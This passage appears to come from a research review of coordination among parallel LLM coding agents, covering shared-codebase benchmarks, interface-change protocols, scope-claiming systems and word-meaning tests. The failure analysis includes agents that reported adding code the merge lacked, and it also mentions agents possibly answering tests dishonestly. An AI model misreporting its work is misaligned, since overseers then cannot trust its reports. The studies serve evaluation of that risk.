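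Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values to use, and the merged program failed.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures by hand and assigned a main cause to each:

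- *Wrong expectations (42%).* An agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist.
- *Broken commitments (32%).* One agent promised to add a check at the start of a function and reported that it had done so, but the merged code contained no such check.
- *Poor communication (26%).* An agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

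CooperBench tests coordination under fixed terms, since the assignments never changed. But agents sometimes changed an interface on their own. The symptoms Khatua and colleagues list include an agent building on an outdated interface because its partner was unclear about a change.

The success rates are probably too low. An audit in *Relic* found that 183 of the 652 tasks have tests that conflict with the instructions or require something the instructions don't specify. In some of these tasks, a setting is named "compress" in the instructions and "compression" in the tests. A single agent faces the same flawed tests, so the flaws don't explain why pairs do worse.

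Newer models have narrowed the gap between single agents and pairs in some runs. With GPT-5.5, a single agent completed 362 of the 652 tasks and a pair completed 329. With Claude Opus 4.6, however, a single agent completed 26 of a sample of 47 usable tasks, and an ordinary pair completed only 13. Relic's pair, which used the same model but added shared records, assigned responsibilities and rules enforced by software, completed 28.

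The difference between 28 and 13 is unlikely to be chance, but a lead of two tasks over the single agent could easily be. On all the usable tasks, Relic's pairs completed 79.1%, compared with 74.4% for the best earlier team. That comparison is weaker because the earlier team used GPT-5.5. The lead also disappears when the flawed tasks are included, with Relic's pairs at 63.0% and the earlier team at 63.5%.

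### Agreements that agents don't carry out

Agents in a shared codebase may work for people who don't know each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 155 tasks of this kind. In 85 of them, two requests call for conflicting edits to the same code, but one solution can satisfy both. In the other 70, the agents write separate parts that must use the same interface. The requests don't change, so these tasks also test agents under fixed terms, but the agents have to make an agreement while they work.

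The table gives the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the 155 tasks.

| How the agents worked | Clashing edits | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 63% |
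| Two at once, each told the other's request | 56% | 83% |

Three open-weight models, each tested with two sets of coding tools, showed the same pattern. When two unaware agents did the work instead of one, the models' average success fell from 60% to 19% on clashing edits and from 72% to 53% on shared interfaces.

The agents' messages were usually about the right subject. In 59% of conversations about clashing edits and 74% of those about interfaces, the agents agreed on specific names or formats, or on who would edit what. Some of these runs still failed because each agent left the merging to the other, both avoided the disputed code, or one caused a new conflict by changing details such as quotation mark style.

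Agents also checked for messages mostly at the start and end of a turn, so they missed about a third of them entirely and read only 21–23% before making their first edit. Agents would often see a notice of new terms too late if it were sent this way. The software that runs the agents could instead show each agent the notice before its next action.

Telling each agent what the other had to build raised their success rate almost to that of a single agent. In these runs, the agents assigned the disputed code to one of them in 85% of their conversations about clashing edits. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. Some of that difference may be because ownership is easier to settle on simpler tasks. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, which would not work for a large team.

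When agents took turns, giving them a record of earlier edits raised the share of handovers in which they overwrote their predecessor's work from 15% to 30%. Transcripts suggest that agents with the record often compared the earlier edits with their own request, took them for mistakes and replaced them. Without the record, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. A log of changes to an agreement should therefore probably state who approved each change and why, so that an agent doesn't mistake an approved change for an error.

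### An interface that changes during the work

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) introduces NP-Bench, a benchmark that provides the closest test of a change of terms. One agent changes how a program stores the amount on an invoice, replacing the field "amount", in dollars, with "amountCents", in whole cents. Meanwhile, a second agent, whose copy of the program still contains the old field, writes code that adds up invoices. The two edits are in different files and merge without a conflict, but the total is wrong or missing unless the second agent has adapted its code.

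Muku compared three conditions. In one, the second agent knew nothing about the change. In another, it received a vague warning that a teammate might be editing a file. In the last, it learned the exact change before it started and was told to write for the new field. In that condition, software also merged the first agent's work before the second agent's.

| Model | No warning | Vague warning | Exact change and merge order |
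|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The zeros follow almost directly from the design, because an agent that has never seen the name "amountCents" can hardly use it, however capable it is. The more informative result is that the larger models acted correctly every time they had the details. Even with the same details, Haiku sometimes made a stray edit or left the change incomplete.

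In the successful condition, the agent received information earlier and in more detail than with the vague warning, and the plan also set the merge order. A detailed warning that arrived late might have worked too, but Muku leaves that test for future work. The samples are also small, and 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 80%. Muku listed by hand which work depended on the field, but in a real project somebody would have to find that out.

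NP-Bench also covers only a change that someone can announce in advance. The second agent writes for the new interface from the start, so it never has to revise finished work. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, deal with interfaces that change later. Three agents build different parts of a program, and each records the interface it promises to provide. The others can start at once, using placeholders that software generates from the promise. If an agent revises its interface, the software responds in three steps:

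1. It looks up which agents have registered that they use the changed part.
2. It notifies them and marks them as *stale*.
3. It prevents a stale agent from completing its task until that agent has read the new interface and registered again what it uses.

These steps guarantee that an affected agent reads the new terms before it finishes, but not that it changes its code. The agent may also keep working under the old terms until it reads the new ones.

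Such revisions are common. In 62% of 104 tasks run with Claude Opus 4.6, an interface changed and the software notified the agents that depended on it. In 54% of the tasks, the software found submitted code that didn't match the recorded promise.

Across five models and three benchmarks, teams using AECP passed 52% of tests on average, compared with 47% for a single agent and about 41% for a team that exchanged ordinary messages. AECP used 46% more tokens than the single agent. The benefit depended on the size of the job. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, the single agent scored highest on the easiest tasks and used the least time and the fewest tokens.

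This comparison doesn't show how much the rule about stale agents contributes, because AECP also shares findings between agents and checks their code. Token use fell by 13% when Xue and colleagues added interface records to a version that already shared findings, but that step added the placeholders, the checks and the rule about stale agents together.

### When an agent needs more than it agreed to

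An agent may discover halfway through that its job is larger than the agreed division of work allows. Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, proposes a way to amend the division without stopping everyone. Before an agent writes any code, it declares which version of the program it is working from and two kinds of scope:

- *Committed scope* covers what the agent plans to change. The software reserves it immediately.
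- *Contingent scope* covers what the agent may turn out to need. The software records it but leaves it open to others.

Suppose an agent has committed to rewriting a login function and has listed a settings file as contingent. When it first tries to edit that file, the software does the following:

1. It narrows the request to the part of the file that the agent needs.
2. It drafts a new version of the agent's declaration with that part in the committed scope.
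3. It compares the draft with every other agent's current declaration.
4. If they are compatible, it adopts the draft and allows the edit. Otherwise, it keeps the old declaration and refuses the edit.

Nikolaev calls the check in step 3 *re-admission*. All four steps form one transaction, so no other agent can claim the same code between steps. The system also uses leases and fencing tokens to block an agent that has lost its authority.

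Claim Plane can also invalidate work that depends on a changed part. If agent B relies on a function that agent A changes, B becomes stale. The software then stops treating B's results as valid, so agents that rely on B become stale too. They all stay stale until the affected work is amended and passes the check again. This goes further than AECP's rule, which covers only agents that registered their use of the changed part. Claim Plane's approach suits chains of promises such as the café's, where a haulier's change affects the café through the supplier.

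A pilot compared two policies on six pairs of features from CooperBench, with one run per policy. The *static* policy reserved everything an agent had declared, and the *dynamic* policy reserved only the committed scope at first. A second paper, *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), repeated the comparison with 30 pairs and three runs of each. The planning model was DeepSeek V4 Pro and the coding model was DeepSeek V4 Flash.

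| Policy | Pilot successes | Follow-up successes | Follow-up runs done one agent at a time | Estimated time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents at once, no control | 2 of 6 | 21 of 90 | 0 | 134 s |
| Static | 6 of 6 | 45 of 90 | 87 | 188 s |
| Dynamic | 3 of 6 | 20 of 90 | 36 | 172 s |
| Always one after the other | 4 of 6 | 45 of 90 | 90 | 181 s |

The static policy more than doubled the success rate but gave up nearly all parallel work to do so. It made agents wait in 42 of the 45 runs whose features CooperBench had labelled as free of conflict. Waiting did not increase the number of successes in those runs, which was 18 with or without it. The whole gain came from the pairs labelled as conflicting, where successes rose from 3 to 27 of 45.

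A simple queue did as well as the static policy and was slightly faster. The static policy's model costs were almost four times the queue's when Nikolaev included planning. The times are estimates of how long parallel work would take, because the experiment sent requests to the models one at a time.

A queue works for two agents, as Mediratta and colleagues also found, but in a group of 100, the last agent would have to wait for 99 others. The dynamic policy was meant to avoid such waiting. It made fewer agents wait, but it failed because the software stopped 46 of the 90 runs when an agent tried to edit something outside both its committed and its contingent scope. In 45 of those runs, the agent had declared the right file but the wrong part of it.

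Claim Plane therefore had a procedure only for amendments that an agent had foreseen. The software never refused a request to move something from contingent to committed scope. Nikolaev plans to add a procedure for unexpected edits that could let the agent continue, make it wait, send the work back for planning or refuse the edit.

These experiments test only a narrow change of terms, in which an agent's permissions grow while its assignment stays the same. The published counts cover added permissions and blocked edits but not invalidated work, so they provide no evidence on how well agents recover when someone else's change makes their work out of date.

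### Rules and approvals that change while work is open

Relic's larger experiments let teams of eight agents write and amend their own rules. A member proposes a rule after repeated problems, other members support and approve it, and software applies it to later work. In one run, changes to shared interfaces kept causing failures, so a member proposed that every such change match a written specification and pass up-to-date tests before anyone could merge it.

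The team adopted the rule at step 21 of 336, and the software first used it to block a merge at step 26. Members amended it at steps 33 and 59. By the end, the software had enforced it 211 times on 12 pull requests, which are proposals to merge code into the shared version. Eleven were merged, between 15 and 112 steps after their first block. The other was still blocked at the end, even though a reviewer had approved it.

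The terms did change during work, but this is a single case with no matching team whose rule stayed the same, so we can't tell whether the amendments helped or disrupted anyone. Relic also keeps one copy of each rule for the whole team, which avoids a period when some agents have the old version and others have the new one. But an agent can still open a pull request under one version of a rule and finish it under the next.

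Relic provides stronger evidence on whether agents follow rules they inherit. In one experiment, new agents with no memory of earlier work passed 25.4% of tests with no rules, 34.6% with a fixed set of rules as text, and 41.2% with the same text and software that applied the rules. Enforcement added 6.5 percentage points over the text alone, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 15.6. The experiment tested whether rules still work after the agents are replaced, but it did not test how agents handle changes to the rules.

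Agents also need a record of decisions that the code doesn't reveal. Muku created a program with two equivalent login modules, only one of which the team had approved. New agents chose the unapproved module in all five runs with each of two models when they had no record of the decision, and never when they had one. Random guesses would be right about half the time, so both models evidently preferred the unapproved module. A team that adopts a new term may likewise have to overcome a habit that its agents share.

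An approval can become outdated too, if the work changes afterwards. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the design company MewDesign handles this with its own coding agents. Each approval names an exact version of the code, an action and an environment, so permission to release version 12 for testing doesn't cover version 13 or a release to customers. In one case, when an agent's code changed after approval, the workflow rejected the old approval and test results, even though both were for the same pull request.

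Five pull requests reached this stage. Three went on to a test release and two stopped. Pang and colleagues had no comparison group, so their report shows that the method can work in a real company, but not how many errors it prevents. They also note that the code could change after an agent checks the version but before its next action, a kind of gap that fencing tokens close.

### Words whose meaning drifts

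Agents outside software development can share a rule and still apply it differently if one changes how it uses a word. Suppose one agent tells another to flag "high-risk" cases. If an update then leads the second agent to use the term only for severe cases, it will miss many cases the first agent wanted flagged, and neither agent will notice.

Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose to test words one at a time. Two agents judge whether a word applies to the same set of cases, and a public record stores their answers. The agents may use the word in important decisions only if they rarely contradict each other. More precisely, an upper limit on their true rate of contradiction must be at or below a threshold, such as 5%. If the agents give definite answers in k cases and never contradict each other, that limit is

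u = z²/(k + z²),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For u to be at most 5%, k must be at least 52. A single contradiction raises the number to 87.

One simulation tested a change of meaning with two agents and six colour words. After the tenth of 50 rounds, one agent began to use a word differently. When the agents kept their original list of approved words, their rate of contradiction rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. That average is still below 5%, so an operator who looked only at it could miss the problem. Regular retests of each word found the one that had drifted and removed it. Contradictions then fell back to about 2%, but the average number of approved words fell from 4.4 to 3.5.

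The agents could restore a word by renegotiating its meaning. The agent that had given more definite answers about the word kept its meaning, the other adopted it, and both retook the test. This brought the average back to 4.0 words. The procedure favours the agent with the longer record, even if the newer meaning is more useful. It also depends on agents answering the tests honestly, and an agent that benefits from an ambiguous term may not.

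The simulated agents followed simple rules with some random errors, so the result shows that the procedure works as designed but provides little evidence about how language models would respond to a request to change a meaning. In a separate content-moderation task, fine-tuned language models contradicted each other 51% less often when they used only approved words. An operator who updates one of those models would need to retest each approved word on at least 52 new cases.
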